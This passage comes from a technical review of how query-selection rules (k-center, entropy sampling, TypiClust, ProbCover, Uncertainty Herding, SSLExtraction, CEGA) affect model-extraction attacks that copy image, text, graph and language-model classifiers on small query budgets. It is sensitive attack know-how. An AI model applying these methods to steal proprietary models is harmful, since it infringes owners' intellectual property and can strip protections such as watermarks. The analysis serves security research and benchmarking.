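| Small image network on MNIST | handwritten letters | 1,863 or 6,317 | 84.9 ± 2.4 | 83.9 ± 3.1 | 82.5 ± 4.9 | 86.8 ± 1.6 |
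| ResNet on CIFAR-10, copied by a small network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 37.2 ± 3.4 | 40.1 ± 1.9 | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, copied by a pretrained ResNet18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.7 ± 0.1 | 69.9 ± 1.5 | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 71.7 ± 0.9 |
| BERT on BBC News | AG News | 474 | 70.5 ± 15.9 | 79.3 ± 12.7 | 76.3 ± 16.8 | 85.5 ± 6.0 |

BERT is a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. For the third row, Karmakar and Basu report 6,317 queries in the main text and 1,863 in the appendix. For the second row, their text gives Marich an accuracy of 86.83%, but their tables give 81.06% for that row and 86.83% for the third.

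K-center was less accurate than entropy sampling in four of the six rows. With about ten runs per rule, only the 23-point gap in the second row is clearly too large to be due to chance. The 3-point gap in the fourth row is borderline, and the other four gaps could be due to chance. In the fifth row, where the surrogate started from a network already trained on other images, all the rules ended within two points of one another.

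The Marich method uses uncertainty first and diversity second. In each round it runs three filters.

1. Keep the inputs with the highest entropy under the current surrogate.
2. For each of these, compute the gradient of the entropy, which describes how small changes to the input would change the surrogate's uncertainty. Group the gradients with k-means, and keep the 80% of inputs closest to the cluster centres.
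3. Find the labelled inputs on which surrogate and victim disagree most, and keep the 80% of remaining candidates closest to them.

Marich had the highest accuracy in every row, but it is doubtful that the diversity step deserves the credit. As printed, the second filter keeps the inputs whose gradient g has the smallest sum of squared distances to *all* the centres c₁, …, c_k. That sum equals

k·‖g − c̄‖² + a constant,

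where c̄ is the average of the centres. The printed formula therefore keeps the inputs nearest to the middle and drops the most unusual fifth, which removes outliers and does not spread anything out. Selecting the inputs nearest to their own cluster's centre would be a different rule, and the software may do that instead. Karmakar and Basu compare the three filters by running time, which does not show how much each adds to accuracy.

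These results conflict with those of *ActiveThief*, which could be because the budgets are smaller, the pools and victims are different, and k-center uses another distance. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, does not rank extraction methods across papers because comparisons often change the detail of the answers, the extra data, the surrogate's architecture and the query strategy at once. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity.

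### Clustering for text

The strongest results for a spread-based method on text come from Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*. They copied four BERT classifiers: one detected hate speech, two judged film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and one sorted news by topic. The victims returned hard labels, the query pool was a large collection of Wikipedia sentences, and the budgets ran from 120 to 960 queries.

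MeaeQ first narrows the pool by topic, using a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For the hate-speech victim, it keeps only sentences for which the model gives a probability of at least 95% that the text is hate speech. It then embeds the remaining sentences, runs k-means with as many clusters as the budget allows queries, and sends the sentence nearest each cluster centre. The selection does not depend on the surrogate, so the copier can send all the queries at once.

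Dai and colleagues describe MeaeQ's aim as choosing the set with the largest sum of cosine distances, which is sum-dispersion, and present k-means as an approximation to it. The two objectives are quite different, as the eleven-point line showed. MeaeQ probably benefits from using k-means instead, because k-means also covers the middle of the pool.

MeaeQ had higher fidelity than entropy sampling for all four victim models at all three budgets, averaged over ten runs. Its lead averaged 11.4 points at the smallest budgets (120 to 360 queries) and 3.7 at the largest (320 to 960). On hate speech with 191 queries, MeaeQ reached 75.8% and entropy sampling reached 53.2%. With 574 queries, they reached 81.0% and 78.7%. MeaeQ's results also varied less between runs in 10 of the 12 cases.

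Clustering alone does not explain the result, because the entropy rule chose from unfiltered Wikipedia. Random sentences from that pool are a poor match for some of the tasks. When Dai and colleagues sent them to a hate-speech classifier, the labels were as unbalanced as 30 to 1. With 191 random queries, fidelity was 45.2% in every run, which is what would happen if each surrogate gave all texts the same label. The topic filter addresses this problem. Dai and colleagues report that both the filter and the clustering contribute, but to separate the effect of spread from that of uncertainty, both rules would have to choose from the same filtered pool.

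The experiment also shows how much the training procedure can matter at these budgets. Dai and colleagues tested random selection in two ways, requesting all the labels at once or over several rounds. On AG News with 600 queries, average fidelity was 74.0% with a single round and 82.4% with several. This 8.4-point difference exceeds MeaeQ's lead over entropy sampling in 7 of the 12 cases.

### Methods that use spread for only part of the budget

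*INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) chooses 45% of its queries by farthest-first traversal, measuring distance between the raw inputs. Another 45% are the inputs for which the surrogate is *most* certain, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. The method then uses the victim's answers to these to train a network that reconstructs typical images of each class. The reconstructions make up the last 10% of the queries. The full method had higher fidelity than ActiveThief at every budget on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

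Gong and colleagues increased the number of queries chosen by the traversal from 1,000 to 4,000, while keeping 4,000 queries in each of the other two phases. Fidelity rose from 80.2% to 89.3% on MNIST, from 72.4% to 75.2% on the traffic signs and from 69.1% to 75.6% on CIFAR-10. These gains do not show that the traversal helped, because 3,000 extra queries should raise fidelity however they are chosen, and the test did not replace the traversal with random choice or entropy sampling.

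The results are also hard to reconcile with one another. For the traffic signs, 12,000 queries split equally between the three phases gave a fidelity of 75.2%, whereas 10,000 queries in the usual proportions gave 86.1%. The usual proportions put only 500 more queries into each of the first two phases and 3,000 fewer into the last. Changing the size of the last phase had little effect when Gong and colleagues tried it. The 11-point difference must have another cause, and it is larger than most of the differences between selection rules in this section.

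AugSteal, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, also combines several techniques. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), it filters the pool with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. It then applies an active selection rule and enlarges the training set by blending and altering images, all with hard labels. A better score for the full method would not show whether the selection rule was responsible, let alone whether the improvement came from spread or uncertainty.

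### Language models as victims

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so the rules above do not apply directly. The surrogate's uncertainty would have to come from the probabilities of the words it generates, and distances from embeddings of the prompts.

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests six ways of copying a language model, but does not compare spread with uncertainty. The victim has 70 billion parameters and the surrogate 8 billion, and the main comparison uses 1,000 queries. Four methods send prompts from a shared pool and differ only in how they train on the responses. A fifth puts prompts from that pool into templates, and the sixth, QEDKS, writes new prompts from templates and follow-up questions.

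The comparison between QEDKS, which writes new prompts, and SeqKD, which takes them from a pool, comes closest to testing query choice, because both train directly on the victim's responses. At this budget, writing new prompts slightly reduced average accuracy on six tasks, from 61.1% with SeqKD to 59.1% with QEDKS. It made little difference to fidelity, which was 0.349 for QEDKS and 0.337 for SeqKD on a score that measures how similar the copy's text is to the victim's.

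## Why can spread-out queries do worse than random ones when the budget is tiny?

K-center performed well at *ActiveThief*'s budgets of 10,000 queries or more, but it trailed entropy sampling in most of the *Marich* comparisons, which used fewer. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested budgets of only 100 and 10 queries in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*. On two of the three datasets where they compared selection rules, k-center produced a much less accurate surrogate than random choice. This is probably because the inputs farthest from everything else are often outliers, and querying them uses up much of a small budget.

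### Copying a graph model with 100 queries

A *graph neural network* classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the researchers in a co-authorship network or the papers in a citation network. Each node has attributes, such as the keywords of a researcher's papers. Each layer combines a node's attributes with those of the nodes linked to it, so after five layers the node's embedding depends on the attributes of all nodes within five links. A final classifier, the *head*, turns the embedding into a class.

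The copier in this study has an unlabelled graph from the same dataset as the victim's, and gets an encoder without sending any queries. It trains the encoder on the unlabelled graph for three small citation graphs, but keeps the encoder's random starting weights for the large graphs. It then freezes the encoder, uses its embeddings to pick the queries, and trains only the head on the victim's hard labels.

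Two of the large graphs, Physics and CS, are co-authorship networks. The victim model classifies the 34,493 researchers in Physics into 5 fields and the 18,333 in CS into 15. The results below are percentages averaged over three runs with a budget of 100 queries.

| Rule | Physics, accuracy | Physics, fidelity | CS, accuracy | CS, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-center | 77.3 ± 4.4 | 77.8 | 54.5 ± 0.2 | 55.0 |
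| Entropy | 56.4 ± 2.3 | 54.1 | 57.9 ± 0.1 | 58.1 |
| Margin | 82.7 ± 0.9 | 83.4 | 75.4 ± 0.3 | 76.1 |
| Random | 86.0 ± 1.5 | 87.8 | 74.2 ± 2.2 | 74.5 |
| Herding | 88.4 ± 0.7 | 87.8 | 76.1 ± 0.1 | 76.8 |
| K-means | 91.2 ± 0.4 | 92.7 | 78.4 ± 2.1 | 79.2 |

K-center scored about 9 points lower in accuracy than random choice on Physics and 20 points lower on CS, and entropy sampling scored 30 and 16 points lower. There were only three runs, but these gaps are far larger than the variation between them. The two rules that follow the density of the pool, herding and k-means, did better than random choice. Herding's lead is small, and on Physics it disappears when measured by fidelity. The evidence for k-means is stronger because it also beat random choice on the other three large graphs, by 2 to 6 points.

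Results depended heavily on the choice of uncertainty score. Margin sampling beat entropy sampling by 26 points on Physics and 17 on CS, where it also did slightly better than random choice.

On Cora, a citation graph with seven topics, the budget was only 10 queries. K-center reached 60.4% accuracy, random choice 56.1% and entropy sampling 31.8%. K-center's results varied by about 7 points between runs, so its lead over random choice may be chance. But k-center clearly did not fail as it did on the other two graphs, even though the budget was smaller. This may be because the copier had trained the encoder for Cora. If the embeddings put each topic in its own region, distant nodes will usually have different topics.

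Podhajski and colleagues repeated the comparison of k-means with random choice using a victim that changes 10% of its answers to a wrong class. K-means stayed ahead on all eight graphs. On Physics, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.0%, while that of random choice fell from 86.0% to 83.9%. Fidelity on Physics fell further, from 92.7% to 84.1%, probably because the test compared the surrogate with the altered answers, which no surrogate could match much more than 90% of the time. On Cora, where one wrong label is a tenth of the training set, k-means reached 61.5% and random choice 42.2%, with standard deviations of 11 to 12 points. The test did not include k-center or entropy sampling, so it is unclear whether wrong labels hurt them more.

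### Why the farthest inputs make poor first queries

Podhajski and colleagues do not report which nodes k-center picked. Yehuda and colleagues plotted k-center's choices for a pool of 600 points in the plane. With a budget of five, it selected only outliers and no points from the dense regions where most of the pool lay.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains five tight groups of 196, each with its own class, and 20 outliers. Each outlier is farther from every other input than the groups are from one another. The surrogate gives every input the class of its nearest query. One query in a group is then enough to label all 196 members correctly, while a query on an outlier labels only that outlier.

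If farthest-first traversal starts from an input in one of the groups, its next 20 queries all go to outliers before it reaches the other four groups. The table gives the share of the pool that each rule is guaranteed to label correctly, excluding lucky guesses about groups without a query. For random choice, this share is an average.

| Queries | Farthest-first | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 65.2% |
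| 10 | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 21.5% | 96.8% |
| 25 | 100% | 97.7% |

Random choice rarely picks an outlier, because outliers make up only 2% of the pool. It does much better than the traversal until the traversal has queried all the outliers, and the traversal overtakes it at 25 queries. The traversal uses 20 queries on outliers whatever the budget, which is two-thirds of a budget of 30 but only 0.2% of a budget of 10,000.

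Real pools differ from this example because groups overlap, a second query in the same group usually gives the surrogate new information, and some outliers belong to rare classes that matter. The example also assumes that the copier wants good average accuracy over the pool. A copier who cared about the worst-covered inputs would have more reason to query the outliers early.

Entropy sampling needs a different explanation, since it does not use distance. One possible explanation is that a surrogate trained on few labels gives unreliable uncertainty scores. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on the whole labelled dataset and used its margins, which should be reliable, to choose images for a second network. The second network started with 10 labels and received 10 more in each round. Averaged over 100 trained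 networks, choosing the images with the smallest margins did even worse than the usual uncertainty rules. Better uncertainty estimates would therefore not have helped at this budget. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that the usual rules may do less badly because their poor estimates make their choices more like random ones.

### Typical inputs first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen and colleagues argue that small and large budgets call for opposite strategies. Their model divides the inputs into an easy region, which contains a share p of them, and a hard region, which contains the rest. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the expected error is

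p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(α·m₂),

where E is a function that falls as labels accumulate, and α is the value of a label in the hard region relative to one in the easy region. In their example, E(x) = e^(−x), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1.

Suppose the copier has so far chosen at random, so that 80% of the m labels are in the easy region. One more label there reduces the error at a rate of 0.8·e^(−0.8m), and one more in the hard region at a rate of 0.02·e^(−0.02m). At m = 1, a label in the easy region reduces the error 18 times as much as one in the hard region. At m = 10, the surrogate makes almost no errors in the easy region, and a label in the hard region reduces the error 61 times as much. The two rates are equal at m = ln(40)/0.78, or about 4.7. That number doesn't apply directly to a real network, but Hacohen and colleagues prove that a single switch of this kind occurs whenever the error falls exponentially.

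They also show that, for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled point, the most probable inputs can serve as the easy region. This suggests looking for dense areas, which a copier can do without any labels. Their measure of density is

typicality(x) = 1 ÷ (average distance from x to its 20 nearest neighbours).

The most typical inputs in a pool tend to be near-duplicates of one another, so choosing by typicality alone would also waste queries. The *TypiClust* method therefore combines typicality with clustering.

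1. Train an encoder on the pool without labels, and compute the embeddings.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels at the end of the round, counting the old ones.
3. Take the largest clusters that contain no labelled input, and query the most typical input in each.

On CIFAR-10, the method did worse without the clustering, and also when it picked a random input or the least typical input from each cluster. Spreading queries out therefore helps even at tiny budgets, as long as the queries come from the dense part of each region. The k-means rule that did best on the graphs is nearly the same, since it queries the node nearest each cluster's centre.

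Hacohen and colleagues tested budgets of roughly one to ten labels per class in each round, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet. TypiClust beat random choice by a wide margin. The other active-learning methods, including k-center and three uncertainty scores, matched random choice or did worse. Giving TypiClust a random seed set, as the other methods had, reduced its lead but did not remove it.

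These experiments took their labels from the datasets, not from a victim model, so they are indirect evidence about extraction. The same is true of *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026), which selects medical scans for experts to outline. With budgets of about 8 to 16 scans, its clustering method matched or beat random choice, though the gains could be small. With ten scans, the average quality score was 0.945 for clustering and 0.940 for random choice, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

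Atypical inputs do become useful at larger budgets. In *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), a reversed TypiClust that queries the *least* typical inputs beat random choice when the budget was large. But it was not competitive with the best methods for those budgets, so being unusual is at most a rough sign that an input is worth querying.

### ProbCover: fix the radius and cover as much as possible

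In a method called *ProbCover*, Yehuda and colleagues dropped the requirement to cover every input, which draws k-center to outliers. ProbCover fixes a radius δ in advance and chooses the set S that maximises

coverage(S) = share of inputs x in P with min over s in S of d(x, s) ≤ δ.

K-center minimizes the radius needed to cover the whole pool, whereas ProbCover fixes a radius δ and maximizes the share of the pool covered. In the example with five groups, let δ be large enough to span a group but too small to reach from one group to another. ProbCover then puts its first five queries in the five groups and covers 98% of the pool, compared with 20% for farthest-first traversal. It then adds the outliers one at a time.

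The change follows from the full version of the earlier bound for a surrogate that copies the nearest query's label:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity),

where purity is the share of inputs that have no differently labelled input within δ. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. In the example, five ProbCover queries give a coverage of 98% and a purity of 100%, so the error is at most 2%. Covering the whole pool with five queries would take a radius that reaches from group to group. Purity would then be close to zero, and the bound would allow an error of 100%. With enough queries, full coverage is possible at a small radius, and minimising the radius makes sense again.

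Finding the best set for ProbCover is NP-hard, as it is for the objectives discussed earlier. The greedy method repeatedly picks the input that has the most uncovered inputs within distance δ, and it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum coverage.

Choosing δ is harder, because purity depends on labels that the copier does not have yet. Yehuda and colleagues run k-means with one cluster per class, treat the clusters as the classes, and take the largest δ for which at least 95% of inputs have only members of their own cluster within that distance. If the clusters do not match the victim's classes, δ will be wrong. The best δ also depends on the budget, and in their tests on CIFAR-10 it shrank as the budget grew.

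They compared ProbCover with k-center on CIFAR-10 at three budgets. With 100 labels and no seed set, ProbCover beat k-center. With 1,000 random labels followed by 1,000 chosen ones, only ProbCover improved significantly on random choice. With 5,000 random and 5,000 chosen labels, k-center improved on random choice and ProbCover was the least effective. *ActiveThief*'s budgets were at least this large, so its k-center results do not conflict with the poor results on graphs.

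### One rule for every budget

A copier would still have to know whether a given budget counts as small. Hacohen and colleagues say the switching point depends on the task and leave the question open. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) divides active learning into three phases, in which representativeness, coverage and uncertainty work best in turn. The phases come earlier on CIFAR-10 than on more complex datasets, so no fixed number of labels separates them.

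*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* proposes a test for choosing between a small-budget and a large-budget rule. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland tried to reproduce the test in *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) and got inconsistent results. They also object that the test requires retraining the model many times and setting aside labels for validation, a serious drawback when there are few labels.

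Their alternative is a single objective that shifts gradually from coverage to uncertainty. It maximises

average over x in P of [ U(x) · max over s in S of exp(−d(x, s)²/σ²) ],

where U(x) is the surrogate's uncertainty about x and σ sets how far a query's influence extends. The exponential replaces ProbCover's sharp radius: an input counts fully if the copier queries it, and less the farther it is from the nearest query.

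The two factors control the shift. If U is the same for all inputs, only coverage matters, and the rule becomes *MaxHerding*, an earlier method from the same group. If σ is close to zero, each query covers only itself, so the rule picks the most uncertain inputs. Bae and colleagues adjust both factors as labels accumulate. They rescale the surrogate's probabilities so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out labels, which makes U nearly constant while the surrogate is poor. They set σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled inputs, which tends to shrink as the set grows.

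That smallest distance is g(S) from max-min dispersion, and it has the weakness described earlier. If the seed set contains two near-duplicates, σ is almost zero from the start, and the rule would turn into uncertainty sampling at the budget where uncertainty sampling works worst. A copier could avoid this by checking the seed set for near-duplicates or using a more robust distance.

The table gives the average difference in accuracy from random choice, in percentage points, for part of their comparison.

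| Rule | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, middle | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | +2.2 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| K-center | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +3.3 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +4.1 | +2.8 | −2.2 |
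| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |

Uncertainty Herding performed best in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget that Bae and colleagues tested. TypiClust and MaxHerding lost most or all of their lead at high budgets, while margin sampling went from slightly worse than random choice to clearly better. Hacohen and colleagues predicted this switch.

K-center does not fit the pattern, because it did worse than random choice in all 13 combinations, including at the high budgets where Yehuda and colleagues, like Sener and Savarese before them, found that it did better. Its deficit on CIFAR-10 also grew from 2.7 points at low budgets to 13 at middle ones, although outliers should matter less as the budget grows. Part of that growth may arise because every network is poor at the lowest budgets, which leaves little accuracy to lose. That cannot explain a deficit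 of 10 points at high budgets, so outliers are probably not the only cause. The experiments differ in their training procedures and budgets, and perhaps in their embeddings, and none isolates the cause.

*Fermat ProbCover* (2026) keeps ProbCover's objective but measures distance along paths through the pool, and recommends exploring the pool before concentrating on uncertain inputs. *k-Volume* (2026) offers one rule for all settings. The copier can apply it to the inputs to cover the region where the data lie, or to the model's outputs to account for uncertainty. In tests on synthetic, tabular and image data, it was always among the best strategies, and it needed less computation than TypiClust or k-center.

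### A mixed rule for copying graph models

*CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied a changing mixture to extraction itself. Its copier starts with two labelled nodes from each class, then sends one query at a time, up to a total of 20 per class. It ranks the candidate nodes by the three scores below and queries the node with the best weighted rank.

- *Representativeness* is the node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph.
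- *Uncertainty* is the entropy of the surrogate's prediction.
- *Diversity* depends on clusters of the nodes already labelled, and is meant to favour kinds of node that are still under-represented.

The weight on PageRank starts near 0.8 and falls towards 0.2, while the weight on entropy does the opposite. By the paper's formula, entropy already outweighs PageRank at the third query after the seed set, so CEGA is mostly an uncertainty method with a short representative phase at the start.

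With 20 labels per class, CEGA still had higher fidelity than random choice on all six graphs, and on five of them it had the highest fidelity of the five methods tested. On DBLP, a citation graph with five classes, it reached 78.5%, against 73.9% for random choice. The comparison didn't include k-center. The closest method was GRAIN, which selects nodes that are both influential and diverse. Its two versions did slightly worse than random choice on DBLP, at 72.7% and 73.4%.

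Wang, Lin and colleagues also removed each score in turn. The figures are fidelity in percent.

| Graph | All three scores | Without PageRank | Without uncertainty | Without diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 93.4 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
| Physics | 95.8 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 95.7 |
| Amazon computers | 90.8 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| DBLP | 78.5 | 74.2 | 65.1 | 78.6 |

Removing uncertainty reduced performance the most, while removing diversity made almost no difference. But this is weak evidence against spread, because the diversity score barely measures it. As printed, the score gives 80% of its weight to being close to the centre of a cluster of labelled nodes, and only 20% to belonging to a cluster with few labels.

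The result for uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the study by Podhajski and colleagues. Twenty labels per class on Physics is 100 queries, the same budget at which entropy sampling reached only 56.4% accuracy in their experiment, so the budget alone does not determine whether uncertainty helps. CEGA's seed set contains two examples of every class, so no class is missing when the surrogate's uncertainty is first estimated. CEGA also queries one node at a time, which prevents a batch of near-duplicates, and uses PageRank to steer it away from isolated nodes. Any of these could explain the difference, and no experiment has tested them separately. The seed set is also a favourable assumption, because the copier has to know something about the classes before querying the victim.

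*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares CEGA with eleven other ways of copying graph models and records the budget at which each method reaches 90% of its own best fidelity. CEGA needed the fewest queries on graphs where linked nodes usually share a class. It was unstable on the graph of Amazon computers, which the benchmark attributes to the large number of links per node, 36.8 on average, and their effect on the centrality score. In earlier tests on that graph by Wang, Lin and colleagues, CEGA's fidelity varied by only 0.4 points between runs. The benchmark's measure also favours methods whose best fidelity is low, because they need few queries to reach 90% of it.

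## How much of the gain comes from the spread, and how much from the representation?

TypiClust and the k-means rule for graph models both choose queries using embeddings from an encoder that uses no labels. SSLExtraction (Luan and colleagues) does the same with sum-dispersion, and has the most striking published result for spread-out queries in model extraction. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 70% accuracy with 500 queries, while the other attacks needed more than 10,000. But SSLExtraction also builds the surrogate on top of the encoder, so the reduction in queries could come from how the queries were chosen, from the pretrained network, or from both.

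### The experiment

Luan and colleagues trained the encoder, a ResNet-50, with SimCLR, a *self-supervised* method, meaning it needs no image labels. To copy CIFAR-10 classifiers, they trained the encoder on ImageNet photographs. They then obtained hard labels for the selected queries and trained a classifier on top of the encoder.

Query budgets ranged from 500 to 30,000. With 10,000 queries, the surrogate reached 85% accuracy, compared with 87% for the victim, and beat ActiveThief, AugSteal and Black-Box Dissector by more than 15 points. The surrogates also rarely kept the victim's watermark.

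Luan and colleagues used the ResNet-50 architecture for every surrogate and ran the rival attacks from their official code, but they do not say whether the rivals' surrogates also started from the pretrained encoder. ActiveThief's probably did not, because the published method retrains its surrogate from scratch in every round. In that case, SSLExtraction's surrogate had learned from over a million photographs before the first query, while ActiveThief's was still untrained.

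SSLExtraction uses the encoder both to measure the distances for choosing queries and to initialize the surrogate. Separating the two effects would take four experiments.

| | Queries chosen without the encoder | Queries spread out in the encoder's feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained from scratch | tested, with pixel distances | not tested |
| Surrogate built on the encoder | tested only approximately | full method |

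The ablation "without SSL" (self-supervised learning) is the top left cell. It removes the encoder from both jobs, so the surrogate starts from random weights and the selection uses distances between images in pixel space. Accuracy was low at every budget, and Luan and colleagues say in their conference slides that it "collapses". The encoder is clearly important, but we can't tell from this test which of its jobs matters more.

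*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of selection more cleanly, though in ordinary active learning. It keeps a pretrained encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features, so any difference in results between selection rules must come from the selection. SSLExtraction does not compare its selection rule with random choice or k-center in this way.

### What changes accuracy at 500 queries

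The closest substitute is a test of how many random swaps SSLExtraction needs when it starts from a greedy set or a random one. Ten swaps can replace at most 10 of the 500 queries, so a random start with ten swaps is close to random choice. The table compares the accuracy from that start with the effect of changing the encoder. All results are for a CIFAR-10 victim and 500 queries.

| What changes | From | To | Gain in points |
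|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the encoder | STL-10: 65.36% | CIFAR-10: 83.15% | 17.8 |
| Self-supervised method | MoCo v2: 58.12% | BYOL: 72.15% | 14.0 |
| Selection of queries | random start, 10 swaps: 61.91% | greedy start, 100 swaps: 65.36% | 3.5 |

STL-10 is another ten-class photograph dataset, and MoCo v2 and BYOL are alternatives to SimCLR. The gap between the best and worst of these three self-supervised methods is four times as large as the gain from selection, though Luan and colleagues call the differences between the methods minimal. With BYOL, 500 queries gave a better surrogate than 5,000 with MoCo v2 (72.15% against 69.55%).

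The largest gain comes from training the encoder on CIFAR-10 itself, which assumes that the copier has unlabelled images from the victim's own dataset. With 5,000 queries, accuracy was 84.87% with that encoder and 77.98% with one trained on ImageNet, a difference of 6.89 points. Increasing the number of queries from 500 to 5,000 with the CIFAR-10 encoder raised accuracy by only 1.7 points.

The encoder does not need to have seen every class. When Luan and colleagues removed all the dogs from the CIFAR-10 images used to train the encoder, the surrogate still classified 82% of dogs correctly. Removing one class at random gave an average accuracy of 87.2%, and removing five gave 83.2%.

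By interpolation from the same tables, nearly random selection needs about 2,800 queries to reach 70% accuracy, and the full method needs about 1,700. If the rivals needed more than 10,000 because they had no encoder, a rough estimate is that the encoder saved over 7,000 queries and the selection saved about 1,100.

This estimate is only as reliable as the tables, which do not fully agree with the headline figure of 70%. For SimCLR encoders trained on outside images, they show 65% to 67% accuracy at 500 queries. Luan and colleagues list 65.36% for an STL-10 encoder in one table, but write in the text that the encoder in the ablations was trained on ImageNet. They also give the budget for the 83.15% result as 500 queries in a table and 100 in the discussion.

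### A second extraction study with a pretrained encoder

*Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks* (Genç, 2024) measures more directly how much an encoder helps. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.4% accuracy that returned only its top label. The copier trained a SimCLR encoder on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then chose queries with a *graph-cut* rule, which favours inputs that resemble the pool but not one another. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent.

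| Queries | Trained only on the victim's labels | Built on the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 48.8 | 85.0 |
| 1,000 | 69.0 | 88.9 |
| 2,000 | 73.1 | 89.6 |
| 4,000 | 83.9 | 91.0 |

With the encoder, 250 queries did better than 4,000 without it. That sixteenfold saving is not far from SSLExtraction's headline figure of twentyfold, though Genç's encoder had the advantage of being trained on images from the victim's dataset.

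At the largest budget of 4,000 queries, the encoder added 7 points, and the selection rule cannot have contributed to that gain. Genç drew the queries from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and set aside 6,000 to measure accuracy, so any rule would have sent all of the remaining 4,000 to the victim model.

The encoder helped less on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It raised accuracy from 70.9% to 74.8% with 1,000 queries and from 84.0% to 87.1% with 4,000. So a pretrained encoder doesn't guarantee a large saving, even when it was trained on the right kind of images.

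Genç also tested updating the encoder while training on the victim's labels. With a linear classifier on top, updating the encoder raised accuracy from 82.1% to 85.0% at 250 queries and from 87.2% to 91.0% at 4,000. These gains are about as large as the selection effect in SSLExtraction. Luan and colleagues say in one place that they froze the encoder and in another that they fine-tuned the whole model, so it is unclear which kind of surrogate they used for their selection results.

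### Do the swaps help?

Luan and colleagues report that querying the greedy set directly, without the swaps, significantly reduced accuracy at budgets below 1,000. They attribute this to the random first point, which influences all the later picks, so the greedy set may leave parts of the feature space uncovered until the swaps correct it.

The 100 swaps in the published algorithm are unlikely to have a large effect, because the greedy stage has already chosen inputs with large total distances. An input drawn at random from the pool will usually have a smaller total than any of them, so the algorithm will drop it. Most of the swaps should therefore leave the set unchanged.

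The effect also looks small in the table of swap counts. With a greedy start and 500 queries, accuracy was 64.26% after 10 swaps, 65.43% after 20 and 65.36% after 100. Any large difference between no swaps and 100 would have to come almost entirely from the first ten, which can change at most ten queries.

Swaps should do more after a random start, because a new input is then as likely to be far from the center as the ones already selected. For 500 queries, the resulting set is roughly what the copier would get by drawing 600 random inputs and discarding the 100 most central. It reached 65.17%, almost the same as the greedy set. So trimming a random sample may be enough to get the benefit, without searching for the largest distance sum.

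At larger budgets, however, the gain from swaps seems implausibly large. With 2,000 queries and a random start, going from 10 to 100 swaps raised accuracy by 2.8 points, from 67.82% to 70.61%, although the 90 extra swaps can replace at most 4.5% of the queries. By comparison, doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 queries, with 100 swaps each time, raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Either the software does more in each swap than the printed algorithm, or results vary between runs by a few points. Luan and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no measure of that variation.

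The evidence for the greedy start itself is more consistent. After ten swaps, it was ahead of the random start at all five query budgets, by 2.35 points at 500 queries and 0.55 at 5,000. If the two starts were equally good and the budgets independent, the greedy start would lead at all five about 3% of the time. In their paper, Luan and colleagues describe the random start as only slightly inferior, but in their slides they call the drop "noticeable".

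A gain from sum-dispersion is somewhat surprising, because queries can have a large sum of pairwise distances without covering the data. Comparing it with k-center or k-means on the same features would show whether another kind of spread works better.

### Why each representation selects different inputs

A distance rule can only spread queries over the differences that its distance registers. Take a greyscale photograph of a dog with 32 × 32 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the photograph by

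√(1,024 × 0.1²) = 3.2.

Replacing the dog's head with a cat's might change an 8 × 8 patch by 0.3 per pixel, which moves the photograph by only

√(64 × 0.3²) = 2.4.

In pixel space, the brighter copy is therefore farther from the original than the photograph of a different animal. Rules based on pixel distance tend to select very dark, very bright and high-contrast pictures, even if the victim model's output doesn't depend on brightness.

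With distances between the surrogate's outputs, as in ActiveThief's k-center, images of a dog and a lorry are the same point if the surrogate gives both the same probabilities. These distances also change whenever the surrogate is retrained, so the most spread-out set in one round may not be the most spread-out in the next.

A self-supervised encoder learns which differences to ignore. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each training image, i and j, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

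−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ÷ sum over k ≠ i of exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

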